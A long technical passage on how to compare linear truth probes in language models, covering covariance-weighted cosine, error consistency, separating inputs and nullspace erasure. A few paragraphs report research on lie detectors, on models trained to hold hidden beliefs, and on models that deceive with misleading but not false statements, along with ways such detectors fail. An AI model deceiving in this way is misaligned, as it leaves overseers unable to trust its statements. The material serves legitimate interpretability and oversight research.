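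This freedom doesn't carry over to a truth probe with a single weight vector, because adding something to that vector changes the answers. It would apply to a probe with separate weight vectors for "true" and "false", where only the difference between the two affects the probabilities. Similarly, Nielsen and Grivas find that cosines between differences of unembeddings do determine which token rankings are possible in a language model. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues use a more general principle from identifiability theory, that a measure of similarity should not change under transformations that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The corresponding requirement for probes is that the measure should not change when all the outputs stay the same.

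### Weights and activation patterns

Even with agreed coordinates, a probe's weights generally don't point in the direction in which the feature moves the activations. Neuroscientists met this problem when they fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes activation patterns from extraction filters. An activation pattern a describes how a signal s appears in the data, x = as + noise. An extraction filter w describes how to recover the signal, s ≈ w·x. A probe's weights are a filter, so they have to cancel the noise as well as pick up the signal, and they can be large on a coordinate that contains no signal.

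Their simplest case has the same structure as the earlier example of truth and sentence length, with a heartbeat in place of length. The best filter is (1, −1), and the pattern is (1, 0). In a second case, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between the classes. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, linear discriminant analysis gives weights proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the channel whose mean is the same in both classes. The weighted combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

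Haufe and colleagues convert a filter into its pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data and dividing by the variance of the output. In the second case, the covariance matrix of the data from both classes together has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), so the pattern correctly points along the first channel only.

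A filter and its own pattern can be almost perpendicular. With Σ = diag(1, 0.0001), the filter (1, 100) has the pattern (1, 0.01) up to scale, and their cosine is 0.02. A difference-of-means probe estimates a pattern, while logistic regression fits a filter, so a single truth feature surrounded by correlated noise would be expected to give a low cosine between the two probes. The two vectors also have different uses. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a surgeon needs to know where a signal is located, which calls for the pattern, while the designer of a brain-computer interface only needs to extract the signal accurately, which calls for the filter.

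Comparing the patterns of two probes avoids this mismatch. In the example of truth and sentence length, the probes (1, 0) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0.71. Their patterns are (1, 0.2) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0.98. But the angle between patterns still depends on the units of the activations.

### Weighting the cosine by the covariance

A small change to the formula removes the dependence on units. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations around their overall mean, with true and false statements taken together. The covariance-weighted cosine is

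cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The plain cosine is the special case in which all coordinates have equal variance and none are correlated. The weighted version is called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, and researchers used it for face recognition in 2003. The name can cause confusion because the better-known Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹. That distance compares data points, while this formula compares weights, which transform in the opposite way when units change.

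The covariance-weighted cosine is exactly the correlation between the two probes' outputs. If m is the mean activation, the outputs of u and v differ from their averages by u·(x − m) and v·(x − m). The average product of these deviations is

E[uᵀ(x − m)(x − m)ᵀv] = uᵀΣv

The covariance of the two probes' outputs is uᵀΣv. Setting v = u gives the variance of u's output, uᵀΣu, and the variance of v's output is likewise vᵀΣv. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation.

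The proof also shows why units no longer matter. Replacing x with Ax changes Σ to AΣAᵀ and the weights to A⁻ᵀu and A⁻ᵀv, and the factors of A cancel in all three terms. The proof also suggests an easier way to compute the measure, which is to run both probes on the same statements and correlate their scores. This avoids building a matrix with 67 million entries.

In the two examples, the covariance-weighted cosine is therefore 0.995 for the pair with a plain cosine of 0.10, and −0.8 for the pair with a plain cosine of 0.83. For the filters (1, 0) and (1, 2) in Haufe and colleagues' second case, the covariance-weighted cosine is 0.90 and the plain cosine is 0.45.

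### How well it predicts accuracy on new data

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (June 2026), Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested whether the weighted cosine predicts how well a probe transfers from one dataset to another. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each of ten datasets about truthfulness, six about gender and eight standard language benchmarks. For every pair of datasets within a group, they split the second dataset in half. They used one half to fit a reference probe and estimate Σ, and the other to measure the AUROC of the probe trained on the first dataset. They then checked how well a linear function of the cosine between the two probes fit this AUROC.

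R², the share of the variation in AUROC that the fitted line accounts for, was much higher for the covariance-weighted cosine than for the plain one.

| Model and datasets | R², covariance-weighted cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, language benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
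| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

At three other layers of the 70B model, the weighted cosine had an R² between 0.963 and 0.990. The weighting has to include the correlations between coordinates. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variance of each coordinate, R² fell to 0.438 on the truthfulness datasets and 0.002 on the language benchmarks, no better than the plain cosine. Standardising the activations adjusts only for these variances, so it isn't enough to correct the angle.

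They also derived the near-straight line mathematically. Suppose half the statements are true. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ_w the average covariance within the two classes. A probe's signal-to-noise ratio is

s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_w w)

The separation s is the gap between the probe's average outputs on true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the outputs in each class follow a normal distribution, the output on a random true statement minus the output on a random false one is also normal, with twice the within-class variance. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

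Take as the reference the linear discriminant probe r = Σ_w⁻¹δ, which has the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, z. The total covariance is Σ = Σ_w + δδᵀ/4, because each class mean lies half of δ from the overall mean. Writing σ² for wᵀΣ_w w, the three parts of the weighted cosine are

wᵀΣr = sσ(1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣw = σ²(1 + s²/4)

rᵀΣr = z²(1 + z²/4)

and together they give

cos_Σ(w, r) = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

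When z is large, this approaches s/√(4 + s²). This expression and the AUROC flatten at a similar rate as s grows, so plotting the AUROC against the cosine gives almost a straight line. Its slope near s = 0 is 1/√π, or about 0.564. For s = 0, 1 and 2, the cosines are 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROCs are 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. A line with that slope through the first point would predict AUROCs of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90.

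The linear law fails under four conditions. The first is using Σ_w in place of the total covariance. The cosine then equals s/z, which doesn't flatten, and R² on the main data falls from 0.98 to 0.83. The second is using a reference probe far from the linear discriminant direction. With difference-of-means probes, R² is 0.79. The third is having classes that even the best probe separates poorly. The slope then depends on z, so datasets with different values of z lie on different lines. In a simulation with z between 0.1 and 2, the overall R² fell to 0.67. The fourth is class imbalance, which makes the slope steeper. When Ying and colleagues simulated datasets in which the rarer class made up between 50% and 0.4% of the examples, R² was 0.84. The assumption of normally distributed outputs seems less important, since the relationship stayed linear in simulations that violated it.

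The practical benefit is smaller than one might expect from these figures, because fitting the reference probe requires labels from the new dataset, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUROC directly. Ying and colleagues propose, as future work, using CCS to fit the reference probe without labels. But Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS can learn different features from different random seeds, so the weighted cosine would compare the probe with whichever feature CCS had learned.

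### Accurate probes correlate because both track the label

The covariance-weighted cosine measures how strongly two probes' outputs correlate on a given set of statements. It is a much weaker test of whether they read the same feature. For example, two probes might output 2y + e₁ and 2y + e₂, where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with variance 1. Each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. Each output has variance 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance is 4, so the outputs correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 even though the probes have nothing in common except that both track the label.

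If the noise terms have correlation ρ, the outputs have correlation (4 + ρ)/5. This correlation is 1 if the noise terms are identical and 0.6 if they are exactly opposite. Any two probes this accurate must therefore have a weighted cosine between 0.6 and 1, regardless of which features they use. The limit on disagreement that Marx and colleagues proved has the same cause.

The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's output and the label. In the June 2026 results, z ranged from 88 to 478 on the truthfulness datasets at layer 33, so the reference probe's output was practically a copy of the label on the half of the data used to fit it. A probe's weighted cosine with that reference was then close to its own correlation with the label, which would predict its AUROC on the other half. z was probably this large partly because of the number of dimensions. One dataset had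 only 371 examples, and a linear probe with 8,192 weights can fit half of those almost perfectly even if the labels are random. The strong relationship between the weighted cosine and AUROC shows that the weighted cosine tracks accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show which feature a probe reads.

Replacing Σ with the within-class covariance Σ_w removes the label's contribution. The result is roughly the correlation between the probes' outputs among statements with the same truth value. For the two probes with independent noise, it is 0, compared with 0.8 using the total covariance. A high value means the probes share something beyond the label, such as giving higher scores to the same true statements. This comparison is more demanding, so it is more informative when both probes are accurate.

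The within-class cosine can still mislead. Two probes that read distinct features may both pick up sentence length, which would make their outputs correlate within each class. Two probes can also read the same feature with unrelated noise. In the example of truth and sentence length, the output of (1, 0) varies with length within each class, while the output of (1, −1) varies only with a little noise. Their within-class correlation is close to zero, even though both read the same truth feature. More generally, the formula s/z implies that any probe noisier than the best one will have a low within-class cosine with it, whether or not the two read different features. For the filters (1, 0) and (1, 2) of Haufe and colleagues, this cosine is 0.64.

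### The choice of statements decides the answer

Both versions of the weighted cosine depend on the statements used to estimate the covariance. For example, the probes (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) correlate at −0.8 on statements with covariance Σ = diag(0.01, 1) and at 0.998 on statements with Σ = diag(1, 0.01). Both correlations are correct for the statements they were computed on.

The mix of statements similarly affects whether a probe that tracks truth and one that tracks common belief look like one candidate or two unrelated ones. Suppose each probe outputs +1 or −1 equally often, without noise. If truth and common belief agree on 99% of the statements, the outputs have a correlation of 0.98. If half the statements are popular misconceptions or surprising facts, truth and belief agree only half the time, and the correlation is 0.

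Two probes trained on different datasets therefore have a different weighted cosine on each dataset. Ying and colleagues use the covariance of the dataset on which they test, which suits their aim of predicting accuracy there. Someone counting features needs both values, and preferably a third from statements on which the suspected features take different values. Low plain cosines between truth probes from different tasks are hard to interpret without these comparisons.

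Computing the correlation separately for each kind of text is better than pooling all the statements, because differences between kinds of text can themselves create a correlation. Suppose two probes have uncorrelated outputs with variance 1 on plain sentences and also on chat-formatted ones, but the chat format raises both outputs by 4. In an equal mixture of the two, the outputs correlate at 0.8 because the format shifts them together, as the label did before.

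## Comparing probes by their answers

Counting how often two probes give the same answer avoids the problem of units, but the raw count is a poor guide when both probes are accurate. A limit that Marx and colleagues proved implies that two probes that each classify 95% of statements correctly must agree on at least 90% of them. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the statements and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. An agreement of 91% is therefore close to what two unrelated probes with this accuracy would reach by chance.

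### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, met this problem when they asked whether image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. They measured error consistency, which is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both probes are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probes' accuracies. A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means that the probes err on exactly the same inputs.

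Suppose the two probes with 95% accuracy agree on 97% of 1,000 statements. Then κ = (0.97 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.68. Each probe makes 50 errors and they disagree on 30 statements, so they share 35 errors, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The lowest possible agreement for this pair is 90%, which gives κ = −0.05.

The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, but Geirhos and colleagues apply it to whether each answer is right. If we instead apply it to the answers themselves, and each probe answers "true" half the time, the chance level is 50% and the same pair gets a kappa of 0.94. That version corrects only for how often each probe answers "true", so any two accurate probes score highly.

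Farquhar and colleagues used the accuracy-based chance level to compare CCS with principal component analysis, which ignores the relation between "Yes" and "No" that CCS rewards. The two methods agreed more often than chance in every case. They took this as a sign that the consistency penalty contributes little to what CCS finds.

Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, are different algorithms that always return the same sorted list. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and the classifier ResNet-50. From results like these, they concluded that people and image classifiers very likely use different strategies.

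For truth probes, a low κ is weaker evidence of different features. The probes with outputs 2y + e₁ and 2y + e₂ from the earlier example have a κ of 0 because their noise is independent, but both could be reading the same truth feature. A low κ shows that the probes' errors have different causes, but those causes may be only noise.

Mislabeled data can also produce a high κ. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 statements have the wrong label and both probes classify all 30 correctly. Both are then marked wrong on the same 30 statements. If each also makes 20 errors on the rest, both have a measured accuracy of 95%, and κ is 0.59 even though their real errors are independent.

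Accurate probes also leave few errors to compare. On 160 statements, a probe with 95% accuracy makes eight errors. Two such probes with independent errors would share at least two of them about 5% of the time, and two shared errors give a κ of 0.21. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend inputs on which accuracy is neither perfect nor close to chance. Similar accuracies also help, because a probe with 95% accuracy and one with 80% can't have a κ above 0.35, even if the weaker probe makes every mistake that the stronger one makes.

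### Using probabilities as well as answers

Two models that give "true" probabilities of 49% and 51% count as disagreeing, although those probabilities are almost identical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate CAPA, a probabilistic version of error consistency. CAPA replaces the observed agreement with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. To calculate chance agreement, it uses the average probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

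The formula simplifies when there are only two possible answers. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that two probes give to the correct answer for a statement, with averages q̄₁ and q̄₂. The observed agreement is the average of q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), and the chance level is the same expression with q̄₁ and q̄₂. The difference between them is twice the covariance of q₁ and q₂, so

κ_p = 2 Cov(q₁, q₂) / (q̄₁ + q̄₂ − 2q̄₁q̄₂)

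CAPA is therefore positive when the probes tend to be less confident in the right answer on the same statements. If every probability is 0 or 1, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

κ_p depends on how confident the truth probes are. A probe that always gives the correct answer a probability of exactly 90% has a κ_p of 0 even with itself, because that probability never varies. Multiplying a logistic probe's weights and constant by ten makes its probabilities more extreme, which changes κ_p without changing any of the probe's answers. It is sensible to calibrate both probes on the same data and also report each probe's κ_p with itself.

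Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to whole language models. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Language models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

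Using one truth probe to check another on the same language model does not provide independent confirmation, even when they agree. Both probes share the gaps in the model's knowledge, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

### From correlated outputs to opposite answers

Under simple assumptions, the correlation between two probes' outputs determines how often they give opposite answers. Suppose the outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and correlation ρ, and each probe answers "true" when its output is positive. If we rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, the angle between the probe directions becomes θ = arccos ρ. In the plane that contains both directions, an activation is equally likely to point any way. The probes disagree when it points to the positive side of one probe and the negative side of the other. This happens in two wedges, each with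 an angle of θ, out of a full circle of 2π. Therefore

P(opposite answers) = arccos(ρ) / π

In the earlier examples, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 10) are 84 degrees apart but have a correlation of 0.995, so they give opposite answers to about 3% of statements. The probes (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) are 33 degrees apart but have a correlation of −0.8, so they give opposite answers to about 80%.

The formula assumes that each probe's threshold is at its mean output. If two probes have identical outputs (ρ = 1), but one threshold is at the mean and the other is half a standard deviation higher, they disagree on 19% of statements, while the formula gives 0%. The formula can also overestimate disagreement when both thresholds are high. If two uncorrelated probes answer "true" only when their outputs are more than two standard deviations above the mean, they disagree on 4.4% of statements, while the formula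 gives 50%.

Real truth probes also violate the Gaussian assumption, because a good probe's outputs form one cluster for true statements and another for false ones. The outputs 2y + e₁ and 2y + e₂ have a correlation of 0.8, for which the formula predicts 20% disagreement. But each probe is wrong on only 2.3% of statements, and the two disagree on 4.4%. The formula is useful for seeing what a correlation could mean, but counting the disagreements directly is better when the outputs are available.

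### Building inputs that separate two candidates

When two features coincide on the available data, researchers need separating inputs to tell them apart. These are inputs chosen so that the two probes should give different answers if they read different features.

To build a test set that separates truth from a rival feature, a researcher crosses the two. If the rival is common belief, this gives four groups: truths that most people believe, truths that most people doubt, falsehoods that most people believe and falsehoods that most people reject. With equal numbers in each group, truth and belief are uncorrelated. The researcher then scores each probe against both the truth labels and the belief labels. A probe that reads truth should score close to 100% on truth and 50% on belief, and a probe that reads belief should do the reverse. A probe that doesn't work on these statements scores about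 50% on both. The belief score is needed to distinguish this probe from one that reads belief, because both score about 50% on truth.

Different inputs separate truth from different rivals, as these invented examples show.

| Kind of input | Example | Rival feature |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Paris is not in France" | The words usually occur together |
| Fiction | "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" | The statement fits a familiar text |
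| Popular misconception | "People use only a tenth of their brains" | Most people believe the statement |
| Stated opinion | Alice calls a hostile review positive | A character believes the statement |
| Instruction to lie | "Give the wrong answer: is Paris in France?" | The model is about to answer "yes" |

The labels can be harder to settle than the wording. People may disagree about whether the sentence about Sherlock Holmes counts as true, and a probe that classifies it as true may reflect a different convention rather than a different feature.

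### Negation and characters' opinions

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) report in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that these probes failed on negated versions of the statements even when the training data included negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency conditions such as those of CCS are unlikely to isolate truth, because other properties of sentences can satisfy them.

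These results are strong evidence against those probes, but weaker evidence about what language models represent. A later paper, *Truth is Universal*, cites the failure on negated statements and reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The activations probably already contained the information needed to do this, and the earlier probes had picked up something else.

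Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS penalties don't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both penalties are zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find it. That depends partly on how prominent the property is in the activations.

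"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested whether unsupervised methods could tell positive movie reviews from negative ones when either "Banana" or "Shed" was appended at random to each prompt. On Chinchilla-70B, the methods' accuracy fell to 50%. Principal component analysis and clustering predicted the random word instead, and so did many of the 50 contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes trained from different random seeds, some of them perfectly.

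They then replaced the random word with a sentence in which Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised probes predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned version of the model T5, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether two words matched, rather than a feature for Alice's beliefs. Each prompt contained "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. Another set of separating inputs could test this explanation, for example by writing "Alice loved it" in place of "Alice thinks it is positive". A probe that detects her opinion would still work on the new prompts, but one that only matches words would fail.

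The effect also varies between language models. In the random-word experiment on Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues found that CCS averaged 53% accuracy on the reviews. This rose to 77% when they grouped similar prompts and normalised the activations within each group, which removes much of the distracting feature. In the experiment with Alice's explicit opinion, only a few of the Mistral-7B probes tracked her opinion. Probes on the other models often tracked it, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

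### Context and instructions to lie

A statement's truth doesn't depend on the text before it, so researchers can also vary that text while keeping the statement the same. Laurito and colleagues put different introductions before the same claims. Average CCS accuracy on Mistral-7B was 66% with a plain question, 73% with an instruction to interpret the claims literally, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three. The introduction therefore affected what CCS, the unsupervised method, found, even though supervised probes could classify the claims equally well each time.

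Schouten and colleagues studied the effect of context more systematically on Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models. They paired a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" with a hypothesis such as "The children are wet", and measured how the premise changed the probability that the probe assigned to the hypothesis. Relevant premises had a large effect. On school science questions, a logistic-regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 when tested without a premise. A supporting premise raised this average to 0.78, and a contradicting premise lowered it to 0.24.

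For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the probability they assigned to a statement about as much as the relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this error, but irrelevant text usually still had at least about half the effect of the relevant premise. These probes therefore measure something that also responds to irrelevant text.

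In another test, premises were marked as incorrect. If a probe tracks what follows from the text, marking a supporting premise as incorrect should remove or reverse its effect. If the probe tracks what the model itself believes, the label should make no difference, because the model would rely on its own judgement of the premise. On the science questions, a logistic-regression probe trained with premises gave 0.92 when the supporting premise was marked correct and 0.60 when it was marked incorrect, which fits the first explanation better. On descriptions of pictures, a similar probe gave 0.90 and 0.81. The model had never seen the pictures, so it had no independent grounds for believing the premise. The probe there may have responded mostly to related wording, as the earlier probes seem to have done with negation.

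Instructions to lie separate the truth of a statement from the answer the model is about to give. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct classify factual statements as true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. It looked for changes in internal activations that occur only under the deceptive instructions. For a given statement, the output of a probe for truth should stay the same across all three kinds of instruction, while the output of a probe for the upcoming answer should reverse whenever the model lies.

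When a prompt tells a model to lie, a probe could detect the instruction instead of truth. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore also tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which needed no instruction to lie. Detectors based on activations did better on more capable models when the lying was prompted, but all of them did much worse on the models trained to lie. This drop would be expected if the detectors partly detected the instruction, although the training may also have changed how those models represent truth.

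Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe should classify these statements as true, while a probe for deceptive intent should flag them. Compared only on outright lies, the two probes could appear to detect the same feature.

### Searching for disagreement without labels

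Building separating inputs by hand requires guessing the rival feature in advance. An alternative is to train classifiers to disagree and then look at where they do. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee and colleagues (2022) train several classifiers that all fit the same labelled data but give different predictions on unlabelled data from the setting of interest. They then use a few labels from that setting to choose which classifier to keep. They report much higher accuracy than earlier methods when more than one feature could explain the training labels.

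For linear probes, the search could return a pair such as (1, 10) and (1, −10) from the earlier ellipsoid of good probes. If the first coordinate is 1 or −1 and the second grows to 0.3 or −0.3 in a new collection of texts, the two probes give opposite answers to every text. Detecting this disagreement requires no labels.

Finding such a pair isn't enough, because the second coordinate may contain only noise. A simple check is to paraphrase the statements. A probe that reads a meaningful feature should usually give the same answer to "France contains Paris" and "Paris is in France", while noise specific to one wording is unlikely to carry over to the other.

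Disagreement also shows which statements are most useful to label. Suppose two probes disagree on 3% of statements, and one of them is right on 90% of those. If we labelled five disputed statements, most of the labels would favour the better probe 99% of the time. If we chose statements at random, we would need to label about 170 on average to include five disputed ones.

Agreement can also help estimate accuracy without labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) compared how often pairs of neural networks agreed on familiar data and on data from a new source. In many cases, the two rates lay close to a straight line, and accuracy followed nearly the same line. If the line maps 96% agreement on familiar data to 82% on new data, a network with 96% accuracy on familiar data should have about 82% accuracy on the new data.

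This helps less in deciding what truth probes read. Baek and colleagues don't claim that the pattern is universal, and they found that the close match between the two lines is specific to neural networks, so it may not hold for linear probes. The pattern would also fail if all the probes read the same wrong feature. For example, probes that read common belief would agree almost perfectly on a collection of popular misconceptions, but almost all their answers would be wrong.

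### Telling noise from a difference in features

Disagreements caused by noise usually lie near the threshold. In the example with outputs 2y + e₁ and 2y + e₂, a mistaken output is on average only 0.37 past the threshold, compared with a typical output size of 2, and 94% of mistaken outputs are within 1 of it. If the probes instead read distinct features, their outputs should often be far from the threshold on opposite sides.

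If two probes disagree only because of noise, refits of a single probe should disagree with one another about as often. Suppose refits on resampled data disagree on 3% of statements and the two candidates disagree on 3.5%. The extra half a percentage point is little reason to count a second feature. But suppose the candidates disagreed on 40 of 1,000 statements, and 38 of those 40 were misconceptions, when misconceptions made up only a tenth of the set. With noise alone, only about four of the 40 would be misconceptions. If the same pattern appeared in every refit, it would be good evidence that the probes read distinct features.

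Agreement can also be misleading when the data contains too few inputs that separate the probes. Counting the statements in each of the four groups shows whether this is the case. For example, if only 10 of 1,000 statements are misconceptions and none are surprising truths, truth and belief differ for only 1% of the statements.

Complete agreement on 10 separating inputs is weak evidence, because probes that disagree on a quarter of such inputs would still agree on all 10 about 6% of the time. Complete agreement on 100 makes a disagreement rate above 3% unlikely.

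The language model must also have learned the correct answers. If it has learned that people use only a tenth of their brains, its activations may not distinguish truth from common belief on that statement, and both probes will classify it as true. Prompting the model directly, or fitting a supervised probe to similar statements, can help show whether it has learned the correct answer. If two probes agree on misconceptions that the model has learned to be false, they probably don't differ in whether they track truth or common belief, but they could still differ on negations or on the opinions of a character in the text.

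## Orthogonal probes, erasure and redundant encodings

Another way to look for a second truth feature is to delete the direction that one probe uses and check whether a new probe can still predict truth from what remains. The best-known procedure of this kind is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, designed it to remove gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. Applied to truth, it has four steps:

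1. Fit a linear probe w that predicts truth from the activations.
2. Remove the component of every activation along w, which gives x′ = x − (x·w / |w|²) w.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered activations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

After step 2, x′·w is zero for every statement. Any weight the new probe put along w would not affect its output, so training with a penalty on large weights leaves that component at zero. Each probe is therefore orthogonal to all the earlier ones, but the number of rounds may not equal the number of truth directions.

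Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of erasure on common words with male, female or neutral associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male words from female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Li and colleagues reasoned similarly about truth when a second probe, orthogonal to the first, still beat chance.

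### Why an orthogonal probe can still be accurate

An invented example shows how one feature can remain after the first round. Each activation has two numbers. True statements are centred on (1, 1) and false ones on (−1, −1), so the class means differ by δ = (2, 2). The noise in the two numbers is uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4. Linear discriminant analysis gives the probe (2, 0.5), which relies mostly on the less noisy number and has an AUROC of 0.94.

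Projecting out (2, 0.5) moves the class means to (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), which are closer together than before but still differ. The only remaining direction is (−0.5, 2), with the sign chosen so that a high score means "true". A probe along it has an AUROC of 0.70, and a second round of projection leaves nothing to read. INLP therefore counts two directions, although a single feature that moves both numbers would produce exactly these data.

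This happens because the probe's filter differs from the pattern that truth produces in the activations. The filter is the probe's weight vector, which points along (2, 0.5), while the pattern is the direction in which truth moves the activations, (1, 1). Deleting the filter's direction removes only part of that movement. Deleting (1, 1) instead would take only one round, because the class means coincide along the remaining direction, (1, −1).

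Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same thing in real word embeddings. One projection along the difference between the class means removed the linear distinction between male and female words, where INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP also improved scores on a word-similarity benchmark and reduced some measures of stereotyping, but adding random projections to the single one produced the same improvements. The later rounds of INLP therefore seem to have acted largely as random damage to the embeddings, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how many gender directions there are.

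Like the angle between two probes, the count also depends on the units of the activations. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a construction similar to the earlier example of truth and sentence length. A label depends only on the sign of a number S, and N is unrelated noise. If the activation is (S, N), the best probe is (1, 0), and removing its direction leaves only noise. If the activation is (S + N, N), the best probe is (1, −1), and removing its direction leaves S + 2N, whose sign still matches the label about 65% of the time. The count rises from one to two, even though both versions contain the same information and a change along a single direction can remove S from either.

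Jin and colleagues ran a simulation with a two-dimensional target and eight-dimensional activations. In the original coordinates, the count was two. When they stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, the count rose to eight, the maximum possible, in every trial. Measuring directions with the covariance of the activations brought the count back to two.

They also tried the procedure on V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, with a probe for whether a hand is touching an object. Before erasure, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 whether or not the activations were stretched by up to a factor of ten. After ten rounds of erasure, new probes averaged 0.67 in the original coordinates and 0.78 in the stretched ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with truth probes, but the algebra doesn't depend on what the label means.

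Even when the right kind of direction is removed, sampling error in its estimate can leave enough information for a new probe to detect the label. Jin and colleagues simulated data with 1,024 dimensions in which a single coordinate determined the label, then removed the difference between class means. A new probe still reached 0.88 when they estimated that difference from 100 examples, and 0.57 when they used 8,000. Truth datasets often have only hundreds or a few thousand statements, so an AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 after one round of removal is weak evidence of a second encoding.

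An orthogonal probe may also be reading a different property that correlates with the original one. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two coordinates, one for which verb comes next and one for its number (singular or plural). In the example's data, "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the number coordinate therefore removes no information about number, because the verb alone reveals it, and removing that information would require deleting the verb's identity too. Similarly, if the true statements in a dataset are exactly the widely believed ones, deleting the truth direction would leave a belief direction that predicts the truth labels just as well. Guerner and colleagues address this by evaluating a candidate direction on artificial activations, which combine the component along that direction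 from one text with the remaining components from another.

### Testing whether the second probe adds anything

The relevant measure is therefore how much the orthogonal probe's output improves the prediction of truth when the original probe's output is already known, not the orthogonal probe's accuracy on its own. Testing this conditional gain requires splitting the statements into three parts. The first part is used to fit both probes. The second is used to fit two logistic regressions that predict truth, one from the original probe's output and one from both outputs. The third is used to compare the regressions' losses. This last comparison needs held-out data because adding an input never worsens the best fit on the data used for fitting.

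When the outputs are normally distributed with the same covariance in both classes, the gain has a simple formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two probes' separations (the signal-to-noise ratios used earlier), and let r be the correlation of their outputs within a class. The best combination of the two has a separation s with

s² = s₁² + (s₂ − r s₁)² / (1 − r²)

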